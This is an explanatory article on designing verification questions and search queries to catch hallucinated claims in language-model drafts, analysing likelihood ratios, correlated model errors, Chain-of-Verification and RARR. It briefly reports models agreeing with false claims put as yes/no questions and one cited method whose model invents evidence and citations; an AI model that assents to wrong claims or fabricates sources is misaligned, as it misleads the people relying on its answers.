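# Writing verification questions and search queries that test a drafted claim

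## What makes a question a real test of a claim

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It can produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, that look much like true ones. One way to find them is to turn each statement in a finished answer into a question, put the question to a model or a search engine, and see whether the response is consistent with the statement.

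Most checks of this kind run through the same steps:

1. A model writes an answer to the user's request. This is the draft.
2. The same model or another one picks out the claims in the draft. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false.
3. For each claim, a model writes a verification question, or a search query if the evidence is to come from a search engine or another collection of documents.
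4. An answerer responds. The answerer can be the drafting model itself, a different model, a search engine, a database or a program.
5. A model compares the response with the draft and keeps, corrects or deletes the claim.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a single model do all of this from memory. Checks on longer texts usually use retrieved evidence. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles and audited the claims in them. They describe splitting a text into claims, retrieving evidence and verifying each claim as the standard way to measure the accuracy of long answers.

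All five steps can run as intended and still catch no errors if a false claim would pass the question about as easily as a true one.

### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose a draft includes the invented sentence "The chemist Ilse Brandt won the Lindqvist Medal in 1987," and the year is in doubt.

| Kind of question | Wording | What a response could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Open | In what year did Ilse Brandt win the Lindqvist Medal? | A wrong year, because the answerer has to supply a year of its own |
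| Closed | Did Ilse Brandt win the Lindqvist Medal in 1987? | A wrong year, if the answerer is ready to reply "no" |
| Presupposing | Why did the jury choose Ilse Brandt for the 1987 Lindqvist Medal? | Very little about the year or the medal, since every direct answer accepts both |
| About a different fact | Where did Ilse Brandt study chemistry? | Whether the answerer has any information on Brandt, and nothing about the medal |

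An open question leaves the disputed detail blank, while a closed question states it and asks for yes or no. A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. Under the stricter definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, taken from Belnap and Steel's 1976 work, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. Someone who rejects the presupposition ("Brandt never won it") gives what philosophers call a corrective answer, which most theorists do not count as a direct answer. An answerer that gives only direct answers will therefore never reveal the error.

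Open questions have presuppositions too. "In what year did Ilse Brandt win the Lindqvist Medal?" presupposes that she won it. If she never did, any year given in reply is wrong and seems to confirm that she did. An open question tests only the detail it leaves blank, so a question that tests whether Brandt won the medal at all should leave the winner's name blank: "Who won the Lindqvist Medal in 1987?"

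A question about a different fact can still test a claim. "When did the jury first award the Lindqvist Medal?" doesn't mention Brandt, but an answer of 1992 would disprove a claim that Brandt won it earlier.

A leading question hints at the answer the asker expects, as in "Brandt won the medal in 1987, didn't she?" Search queries can do the same. Stafford, in *Confirmation bias in search*, asked Google whether Sheffield is an unsafe city and got a result ranking it the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, though it is the only major city there. The same question with "safe" returned a statement that Sheffield is among the safest major cities in the UK. This is an anecdote, and some readers who tried both searches saw no difference.

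### Putting a number on a test

The likelihood ratio measures how much a response counts for or against a claim. It is the probability of getting that response if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the response carries no information. Rusconi and McKenzie (2013), in *Insensitivity and Oversensitivity to Answer Diagnosticity in Hypothesis Testing*, set out the rule for using it, which is Bayes' theorem written in odds (the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false):

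odds after the response = odds before the response × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that the claim about Brandt has a 0.70 chance of being true before any check, which makes the odds 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. Suppose also that the answerer replies "yes" to the closed question 98% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is then 0.98 / 0.80, about 1.2. A "yes" therefore raises the odds to 2.86, and the chance that the claim is true rises only from 0.70 to 0.74.

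Now suppose the open question returns a matching year 80% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A match is then 8 times as likely if the claim is true, so finding one raises the odds that the claim is true to 18.7 to 1, a probability of 0.95. The table shows the expected results of asking both questions about 1,000 claims like this one, of which 700 are true and 300 are false.

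| | Closed question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim is true after "yes" or a match | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a claim is true after "no" or a mismatch | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| True claims wrongly flagged, out of 700 | 14 (2%) | 140 (20%) |
| False claims caught, out of 300 | 60 (20%) | 270 (90%) |

The closed question rarely gets a "no" when the claim is true, and a "no" is stronger evidence of a false claim than a mismatch on the open question. But only 74 of 1,000 answers are "no", and 240 false claims get a "yes".

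Rusconi and McKenzie call a question asymmetrically disconfirming when its "no" is more informative than its "yes". In their example, an imaginary planet has equal numbers of two creatures, Gloms and Fizos, and 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos drink gasoline. A creature that says it drinks gasoline is a Glom with probability 0.64, while one that says it doesn't is a Fizo with probability 0.83. People tend to miss this difference. In an earlier experiment that Rusconi and McKenzie review, participants estimated it at 6 percentage points on average, when it was 19. In their own experiments, people did worse when "no" was the more informative answer. Anyone reading many "yes" replies from a model that seldom disagrees is in the same situation.

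A likelihood ratio applies to a single response. To judge a question before asking it, one has to average over the possible responses, as Nelson (2005) explains in *Finding useful questions*. One measure Nelson compares is probability gain, the amount by which asking the question improves the chance of guessing right. Without a check, the best guess about each of the 1,000 claims is "true", which is right 70% of the time. Asking the closed question raises that to 74.6%, and asking the open question raises it to 83%. Nelson argues against averaging the likelihood ratios themselves. A response that completely rules out a hypothesis has an infinite ratio, so any question with the slightest chance of producing such a response would count as infinitely useful.

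The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo starts from a similar intuition. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. By that standard, the open question is a fairly severe test because it has a 90% chance of exposing a false claim, while the closed question, at 20%, is a weak one. But Mayo distrusts likelihood ratios because they can look impressive when nobody has tried hard to find the flaw, and two of the reasons apply directly to checking a draft.

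Reporting only the results that match a claim overstates the evidence for it. Suppose a model writes five open questions about the same claim and reports only one that matched. If the results are independent and each has a 10% chance of matching a false claim, at least one of the five will match a false claim 41% of the time. A true claim will nearly always get at least one match. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.4 instead of 8, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.85 instead of 0.95. Counting every result avoids this error.

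The choice of alternative also matters. A page stating that Brandt won several prizes in the 1980s is much more probable if she won the medal in 1987 than if she won it in 1967, so the ratio between those two years is high. But the page doesn't help rule out 1986. The alternative has to include every way the claim could be false, and for a date the most likely error is usually a small one.

### Where the illustrative numbers could be wrong

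The figure of 80% for "yes" replies to false claims assumes an answerer that tends to agree. Dhuliawala and colleagues saw this tendency in a few examples with ChatGPT, but it is not universal. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) turned neutral two-way choices about English legal texts into yes/no questions, and all five models tested chose "no" more often, with increases of between 31% and 203%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

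A closed question tests a claim well when the answerer replies "no" to false claims much more often than to true ones. A general lean towards "no" does not make the question a better test. For example, an answerer that replies "no" to 80% of false claims and 60% of true ones catches many errors, but if a claim starts with a 0.70 chance of being true, a "no" lowers that chance only to 0.64.

How much false flags matter also depends on how accurate the draft was. If 950 of the 1,000 claims are true, the same open question flags 190 true claims and 45 false ones, so fewer than one flag in five is right. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that checked medical answers claim by claim against short passages from cardiology guidelines. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the verifier's refutations were real hallucinations,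 and two independent verifiers agreed only moderately. The system was still useful. It began with 284 confirmed hallucinations and ended with 32 final answers that contained a real error. False flags are tolerable when flagged claims are sent back for correction, but much less so when they are deleted.

An answerer may also find nothing, an outcome the two-way calculation leaves out. Saeed and Razniewski sort claims into supported, refuted and insufficient. For articles by GPT-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. A two-label scheme would have counted the undecided claims as refuted, making the model look wrong far more often than the evidence showed. How much a failed search counts against a claim depends on the fact. A search for an obscure detail is about as likely to find nothing whether the claim is true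 or false, so the ratio is close to 1. Finding nothing does count against the claim if it describes an event that every newspaper would have covered.

### Copying and shared false belief

A check needs an answerer whose response does not simply follow the draft. The answerer can lose that independence in two ways, which need different remedies.

Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that models tend to repeat false statements already in their context, so a model that can see the draft may copy its errors when answering verification questions. Factored answering avoids this by putting each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft. Details from the draft can also bias a search. Saeed and Razniewski retrieved evidence with only the subject's name as the query, so that nothing else in the article could influence which pages came back. However, a search for "Ilse Brandt" may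 miss the one page that gives the year of the medal.

A closed question reveals part of the draft even when the draft itself is left out of the fresh prompt. "Did Ilse Brandt win the Lindqvist Medal in 1987?" includes the year being checked. An open question, such as "When did Ilse Brandt win the Lindqvist Medal?", avoids this.

Shared false belief is the harder problem, where "belief" means the answer a model tends to give. If training has left a model with a strong association between Brandt's medal and 1987, it will write 1987 in the draft and again in response to a clean prompt, without copying the draft. If this raises the rate at which false claims get a matching answer in the worked example from 10% to 50%, the likelihood ratio of a match drops from 8 to 1.6, and a match raises the probability that the claim is true only to 0.79. The open question then catches 150 false claims instead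 of 270. Its probability gain almost disappears, because 71% of guesses are right after asking it, compared with 70% without asking.

Some errors in drafts are slips that the same model gets right when a question isolates the fact, but others recur when the model is asked again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly and sampled 15 more answers to each. They call an error self-consistent if all the answers have the same meaning. Across nine models of different sizes, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A method that detects errors by looking for disagreement between samples did about as well as guessing on self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse.

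Repetition by the same model is weak support for a claim. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the samples from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. A factored open question to the drafting model often produces little more than a repetition.

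The evidence conflicts on whether a different model would do better as the answerer, partly because the studies measure different things. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors and found that Llama3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of them. That is a strict criterion, and the models were free to write any answer.

On multiple-choice tests, models that answer wrongly often choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options, they would agree one third of the time by chance. They agreed substantially more often than that, and agreement was highest between accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time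 on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Part of this agreement comes from the format, since a single tempting wrong option concentrates the errors. Open questions spread wrong answers more widely, which is another reason to prefer them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects these findings to the worked example. Let two models judge the same false claims, let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which they wrongly accept them, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

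p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both error rates are 10%, the chance that one model accepts a false claim the other has already accepted is 0.10 + 0.90ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With no correlation, this is 10%, as in the original example. A correlation of 0.44 raises it to 50%. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. In the example, those correlations lower the chance that the claim is true after a match from 0.95 to 0.81 and 0.85, respectively. These figures are only a rough guide, because the study used fixed true-or-false statements and no open questions.

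Their direct measurement supports the same conclusion. Choosing the second model from another family reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The second model's accuracy matters at least as much as whether it comes from a different family.

Asking a closed question both ways round is an easy way to catch a model that says "yes" to everything, but it misses one with a settled false belief. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is the greater number must be wrong about one of them, and you can see this without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of 100 such pairs in which two models both accept the false statement 10 times. If both models also accept the true statement in 6 of those cases, the contradiction exposes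 those 6 errors. In the other 4, the models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be and the errors go undetected.

Systems that check drafts differ mainly in how they word the question, what the answerer can see, and who or what the answerer is. The wording can require the answerer to supply the claimed fact or only to agree with it. Hiding the draft prevents copying. The main protection against shared false beliefs is an answerer that draws on something other than a model's memory, such as a database, a search engine or a program that does the calculation, though web pages can contain the same mistake that the model learned from them. An independent answerer also has to know enough to confirm true claims. One that returns a matching year for 30% of true claims and 3% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 10, better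 than any in the worked example, but it would flag 490 of the 700 true claims.

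## Chain-of-Verification: questions planned from a draft and answered without it

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested Chain-of-Verification mainly on Llama 65B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. In this method, a single model checks its own draft using only its memory. Any improvement therefore has to come from asking the model for the same facts in a different way, so the results are direct evidence of how much the question matters.

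### The four prompts

Llama 65B was not trained to follow instructions, so each prompt starts with three worked examples for the model to imitate. The steps for writing biographies are as follows.

1. **Baseline response.** The prompt shows three requests for a biography, each with a finished biography, and then the new request. The model's continuation is the draft.
2. **Planning.** The prompt shows the request and a passage of the draft. The model then writes a list in which each line pairs a fact from the passage with a verification question. Long prompts did not fit into Llama's context, so the draft goes in roughly one sentence at a time.
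3. **Execution.** The model answers the questions.
4. **Final response.** The prompt contains the original passage, the words "From another source", and the questions with their answers. The worked examples show a revised passage that keeps only what the two have in common.

The questions have no fixed template, but the worked examples steer the model towards open ones. For a statement that the Mexican-American War lasted from 1846 to 1848, the sample question is "When did the Mexican American war start and end?", which mentions neither date.

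The phrase "From another source" is untrue, since the answers come from the model that wrote the draft. It could lead the model to treat agreement between the draft and the answers as independent confirmation.

### What the answerer can see

The variants differ mainly in what the prompt contains when the model answers a question.

| Variant | What the model sees while answering | How it compares answers with the draft |
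|---|---|---|
| Joint | The request, the draft, and all earlier questions and answers | While writing the final response |
| Two-step | All the questions together, without the draft | While writing the final response |
| Factored | One question | While writing the final response |
| Factor+revise | One question | In a separate prompt for each fact, before the final response |

In the joint variant, the model writes each question and immediately answers it with the draft still in view, so it can copy the draft's error. The two-step variant removes the draft but keeps the questions together, so the other questions and answers could still influence each answer. For example, a model that sees a dozen questions about where various politicians were born might infer that they share a birthplace, and a few answers of "New York" would make that inference more likely.

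With factored answering, an error in the draft can reach the answerer only through the wording of the question. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks ChatGPT for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. The question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" repeats the name from the draft but not the city, and the answer, Chicago, exposes the error.

In all four variants, the model sees the draft when it writes the questions. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), which uses the factored variant as a strong baseline, describes both its planning and its answering as independent, but in the original method only the answering is. The final prompt also contains the draft, so a model can answer a question correctly and still copy the old error into the final response.

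Factor+revise guards against this with an extra prompt for each fact. The prompt contains the fact from the draft, the question and the answer, and the model labels the fact consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent. The final prompt includes those labels. This method needs many more model calls, but they can run in parallel.

### Results on Llama 65B

| Test | Measure | No check | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
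|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists (56 questions) | Precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Wiki-Category lists (55 questions) | Precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| MultiSpanQA (418 questions) | F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies | FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |

The Wikidata questions have the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with correct answers taken from Wikidata, a public database. Precision, the share of listed names that are correct, more than doubled with the two-step variant, almost entirely because the lists became shorter. Across the 56 questions, the average answer went from 2.95 wrong names to 0.68, and from 0.59 correct names to 0.38. More than a third of the correct names were lost, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small.

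If the final lists contained no new names, these counts mean that a correct name survived the check 64% of the time and a wrong one 23% of the time. A correct name was therefore about 2.8 times as likely to survive as a wrong one, which is a rough likelihood ratio for the whole procedure. The same calculation gives 2.4 for the factored variant and 2.1 for the joint one. Because only 17% of the names were correct to begin with, nearly two thirds of the surviving names were still wrong, even with the ratio of 2.8.

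The Wiki-Category questions are harder ("Name some endemic orchids of Vietnam"), and the published precision for two of the variants doesn't match their answer counts. The two-step variant averaged 0.50 correct and 0.52 wrong answers per question, a precision of 0.49, but the paper reports 0.21. The factored variant's counts give 0.25, but the paper reports 0.22. The figures for the unchecked and joint versions match their counts. At least one number in the table must be wrong, so it can't show whether the two-step or the factored variant did better on this task.

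MultiSpanQA has questions with several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year, and the model had to answer them from memory. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the correct answers that the model gave. Factored answering raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46, so the check also added correct answers here, whereas in the list tasks it worked by deleting answers. The joint variant reached the same precision but a lower recall of 0.42.

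For biographies, the measure was FActScore, which splits a text into small facts and uses a language model with retrieved documents to estimate what share of them the evidence supports. The factor+revise variant raised the score from 55.9 to 71.4, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the two suggests that supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

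| | Supported facts per biography | Unsupported facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise removed about half of the unsupported facts and very few of the supported ones. Moving from joint to factored answering, which hides the draft, added 2.9 points, and adding a prompt to explicitly compare the answers with the draft added another 7.7. A good question doesn't help if the model overlooks that the answer contradicts the draft.

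Shorter text alone does not explain the gain. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut the much longer biographies of another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, its FActScore rose only from 41.3 to 42.7. A different weakness of FActScore, described by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, is that it gives credit for any supported claim, even if it is irrelevant to the request. They tested five training methods using a related metric, and excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the methods that gave long answers. They did not test Chain-of-Verification, which shortens answers and is therefore less likely to pad them.

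With the check, Llama 65B scored higher than ChatGPT (58.7) and the web-searching PerplexityAI (61.6). PerplexityAI still did better on very rare facts, where questioning a model helps little if it never learned the answer.

### Open and closed questions compared

On the Wiki-Category task, Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the wording of the questions. They compared a fixed yes/no template, "Does X answer the question", with yes/no questions and open questions that the model wrote itself.

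| Verification questions | Precision, joint | Precision, factored |
|---|---|---|
| Templated yes/no | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

This pattern would be expected if errors spread by the routes described above. Switching from yes/no to open questions makes no difference when the model can see the draft, because it can read the disputed detail there anyway. Hiding the draft raises precision by 0.04 for yes/no questions and by 0.07 for open ones, so open questions do better when the draft is hidden.

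This pattern rests on few items, however. With factored answering, the model listed about two items per question, or roughly 112 over the 55 questions. If the lists were about equally long for each kind of question, the difference between 0.19 and 0.22 is three or four items. If the items are treated as independent, that difference is only a little more than half its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), which is about 0.054. Detecting a true difference of this size 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 2,800 items for each kind of question, or some 1,400 questions instead of 55.

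Hiding the draft has a larger effect when the questions are open (0.15 against 0.22), but the difference is still only about 1.3 standard errors. The improvement over no check at all is better established, at about 2.3 standard errors here and 2.8 for the two-step variant on Wikidata. These estimates are rough because errors on the same question tend to be correlated, which makes the real uncertainty larger, while testing every variant on the same questions makes it smaller. The table slightly supports the argument that open questions work better, but doesn't prove it.

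The paper also includes two examples with ChatGPT. When asked for the birth date of Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, ChatGPT correctly gave July 29, 1957, but it agreed when asked whether he was born on July 27, 1957. When asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, it correctly said Washington, D.C., but it agreed when asked whether he was born in Boston. That second reply then contradicted itself by naming a hospital in Washington as his birthplace. In both cases, the model could produce the right answer but agreed with a wrong one when asked a yes-or-no question.

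The authors chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't infer from them how common it is. But they show why reading only the first word of a reply is risky. A program that looked for "yes" would have recorded Boston as confirmed.

### The 17% and 70% figures

Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that models answer short verification questions more accurately than they write long answers. In their Wikidata task, only about 17% of the names in the model's unchecked lists were correct, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the questions about individual names.

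The 17% and 70% figures do not show that accuracy improved on the same facts, because they measure different things. The 17% is the share of listed names that belong on the list, and the 70% is the share of birthplaces that the model gave correctly. Hillary Clinton's presence on a New York list counts as a failure in the first figure, even though the answer "Chicago" counts as a success in the second. Listing politicians born in a given city is also harder than answering a question about one person, because the model has to recall people who fit instead of a fact about someone already named.

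We can still use the 70% figure to predict how well the check should work. If the model is right about 70% of birthplaces, for correct and wrong names alike, then 70% of the correct names should survive. At most 30% of the wrong names should survive, since a correct birthplace always rules them out. Applied to the original lists, these rates give a precision of at least 0.32. The factored variant achieved 0.32.

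That match is less favorable than it looks, because a wrong answer can still expose a wrong name. A model that mistakenly placed Clinton's birth in Boston would still have shown that she does not belong on a New York list. If the model's mistakes had been scattered over many cities, far fewer than 30% of wrong names should have survived, yet with factored answering about 27% did. Perhaps the mistakes mostly repeated the city in the draft, which would be a case of shared false belief. The model may also have answered less accurately about the wrong names than about the correct ones, or kept names in the final response that its own answers had contradicted. Publishing the answers next to the final lists would show which of these happened.

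### A question that misses its claim

The paper illustrates the comparison step with a draft that mentions the United States' annexation of Texas in 1845. The answer to the verification question "When did Texas secede from Mexico?" is 1836, and according to the paper, the model should detect an inconsistency.

Both dates are correct, because Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States in 1845. Asking when Texas broke away would produce the answer 1836 whether the annexation took place in 1845, 1844 or 1850, so the likelihood ratio for any of those dates is 1. The question could only expose an error if the draft put the annexation before the secession. A model that followed the example would flag a true claim and might replace a correct date with a wrong one.

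The question doesn't test the claim because it is about the wrong event. This is true even though the question is open, factored answering would hide the draft from the answerer, and the answer is correct. "When did the United States annex Texas?" would have tested the claim.

The method has no step that would catch this. The planning prompt puts each fact next to its question, where a check would fit naturally, but the model goes straight on to answering. A simple safeguard is to write down the answer the claim predicts before asking the question. For the annexation question, the prediction is 1845. For the secession question, it is only "before 1845", which 1836 satisfies. A person or model that had written this down would have seen that the answer was compatible with the draft and that the question was a poor one.

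### Later models

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), also at Meta, tried the factor+revise variant on Llama 3.1 in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, using an adapted public implementation. They asked for long, detailed answers to four sets of prompts. They scored the answers with VeriScore F1, which combines the share of claims that web search results support with a measure of whether the answer has enough supported claims.

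| Model and method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no check | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| 70B, Chain-of-Verification | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| 70B, Chain-of-Verification with retrieved passages | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| 70B, retrieved passages only | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no check | 63.1 | 51.0 | 65.3 | 28.9 |
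| 8B, Chain-of-Verification | 44.1 | 38.7 | 51.3 | 25.1 |

The larger model showed no meaningful gain, and the smaller one lost up to 19 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to length, since the checked answers were precise but often too short. A GPT-4o judge also preferred the 70B model's unchecked answers in 61% to 69% of comparisons. Giving the model retrieved passages during verification helped somewhat, but putting such passages before the original request, with no verification questions, worked better on every set.

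Much of the apparent conflict with the 2023 results comes from the scoring. If S is the number of supported claims, T the number of all claims and K the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer, the score for one answer is

precision P = S / T, recall R = min(1, S / K), F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For biographies, Chen and colleagues set K at 43. With the 2023 averages in the same formula, the score of the Llama 65B biographies rises from about 31 without a check to about 32 with factor+revise, although the share of unsupported facts fell from 44% to 29%. A K of 43 is a harsh standard for texts that had fewer than 17 facts to start with. Whether Chain-of-Verification is an improvement depends on how much a reader minds losing detail, which FActScore does not penalize.

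On questions with a single correct answer, length matters less. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy, averaged over several models, by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, and lowered it by 1.4 on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy rose by between 4 and 10 points on three sets of mathematics problems and by 18.9 on GPQA. Part of the GPQA gain may come from getting answers into a form that the scorer could read, because the starting accuracy was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They also report an average of one call per problem on one mathematics set, which suggests that the answering was not factored.

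Their most useful result concerns Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Over three difficult sets, the method corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. An equation from Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, shows what follows from such rates. Let e₀ be the error rate before the check, d the chance of flagging a wrong answer, r the chance of repairing it once flagged, f the chance of flagging a right answer and b the chance of then breaking it. The error rate afterwards is

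e₁ = e₀(1 − dr) + (1 − e₀)fb

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dr is 0.408 and fb is 0.075, so the check helps only if more than 15.5% of the original answers are wrong. On HotpotQA alone, it corrected 52.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. But the model's unchecked accuracy there was already 88.3%, so the two effects almost cancel out, leaving a gain of about 0.2 points. As models make fewer mistakes, a check has to raise fewer false alarms to be worth running. Tie and colleagues similarly found that self-correction in general gave reasoning models only marginal gains.

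In 2026, Polat and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B on facts about chemical compounds and materials, such as molecular formulas and formation energies. Chain-of-Verification without tools did not improve results for any kind of fact they examined. A program that checked claims against chemical databases and returned the correct value for the ones it flagged cut the error rate for formulas from 22% to 4%.

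Rare facts explain most of the contrast. The models made no errors in the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58% wrong for the most recent ones. When a model has never learned a formula, asking again may produce a different wrong formula. The mismatch is a useful warning, but it doesn't give the model the correct formula. In the equation, d can be high while r stays close to zero. The model could still delete the claim, as in the list tasks of 2023, but a user who asked for the formula would then get no answer. GPT-5.5 got only 1% of formulas wrong before any checking, so a check could improve almost nothing.

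Later evidence supports hiding the draft more strongly than it supports the method as a whole. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with and without an incorrect earlier attempt in the prompt, and instructed them to verify the attempt first. With the attempt included, the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 47% to 17% on a hard subset of GPQA. On selected problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-5 dropped from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%, though they lost no accuracy on some other sets. Most of these tasks test reasoning rather than factual recall, and the subsets were small.

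Cheng and colleagues also found that telling a model the attempt was wrong did not restore its accuracy on most tasks. The exception was MMLU, the benchmark that depends most on knowledge. This matters for the last step of Chain-of-Verification, which puts the old passage back in the prompt. If the revision only has to change a date, warning the model that the date is wrong may be enough. If the error runs through a chain of reasoning, it is safer to leave out the old passage and have the model write a new one from the checked facts.

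*Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025) describes a similar method and reports large gains, but it isn't useful as a replication because its introduction calls the experimental results "fabricated" and the model makes up both the evidence and the citations in the verification step. More serious work, including *Do I Really Know?* (2026), trains models to question their own answers instead of prompting them to.

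## RARR: turning a passage into search queries

Chain-of-Verification takes its answers from the model's memory, so it can't supply a fact the model never learned. *RARR*, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), sends the questions to a web search engine instead. It takes a finished passage from any language model, looks for web pages that support it, and edits the parts the pages contradict. Attribution means that a reader can trace a statement to a source that supports it. Gao and colleagues avoid calling this fact-checking because the source may be wrong.

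### From passage to revised passage

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, writes the queries, compares the evidence with the passage and makes the edits. It had no extra training for these tasks, only prompts with a few worked examples.

1. The query prompt shows six short passages with suitable search queries, followed by the new passage. PaLM writes three lists of queries, and RARR uses every query that appears in any of them.
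2. Google Search returns five pages for each query. RARR cuts them into overlapping windows of four sentences, and a smaller model scores how relevant each window is to the query. RARR keeps only the best window.
3. PaLM reads the passage, the query and the evidence, and decides whether the passage and the evidence imply the same answer to the query. Gao and colleagues call this the agreement model.
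4. If the answers differ, PaLM identifies the wrong part and rewrites the passage. RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half of the text.
5. After working through all the queries, RARR picks up to five pieces of evidence to present as sources.

The search engine receives only the query, not the passage, so retrieval works like factored answering. But RARR keeps only the best-matching window for each query, so the agreement model never checks the other pages, even if one contradicts that window. The relevance score also doesn't account for how reliable a page is.

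The agreement step keeps the editor from changing a passage to match evidence that is merely on the same topic. When Gao and colleagues removed this step, the editor changed a statement that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. It wrote that ballast water had brought the starfish, although the evidence only described ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general.

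### The nasal-cycle demonstration

According to the first sample passage in the query prompt, the nose switches back and forth between nostrils (about every 45 minutes during sleep), and this switching prevents a buildup of mucus and is called the nasal cycle. The prompt gives four queries for this passage, reproduced here with their original grammar.

| Query | What it leaves blank | What it takes for granted |
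|---|---|---|
| Does your nose switch between nostrils? | Nothing, since it is a closed question | Nothing in dispute |
| How often does your nostrils switch? | The 45 minutes | That the nostrils switch |
| Why does your nostril switch? | The reason | That the nostrils switch |
| What is nasal cycle? | The meaning of the term | That the term exists |

The query "How often does your nostrils switch?" tests the 45-minute figure. In the demonstration, the search finds an article that gives about two hours, citing a small 2016 study in the journal *PLOS One*. The agreement step detects the conflict, and the edit step replaces 45 minutes with 2 hours.

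The query "Why does your nostril switch?" assumes that the switching happens. That is safe here only because another query, "Does your nose switch between nostrils?", tests the assumption. A different sample passage gives a reason for a British politician's suspension from the Labour Party, and its only query asks why the party suspended the politician. No query tests whether the suspension happened. It did, but a model that imitates this example could leave an invented event untested.

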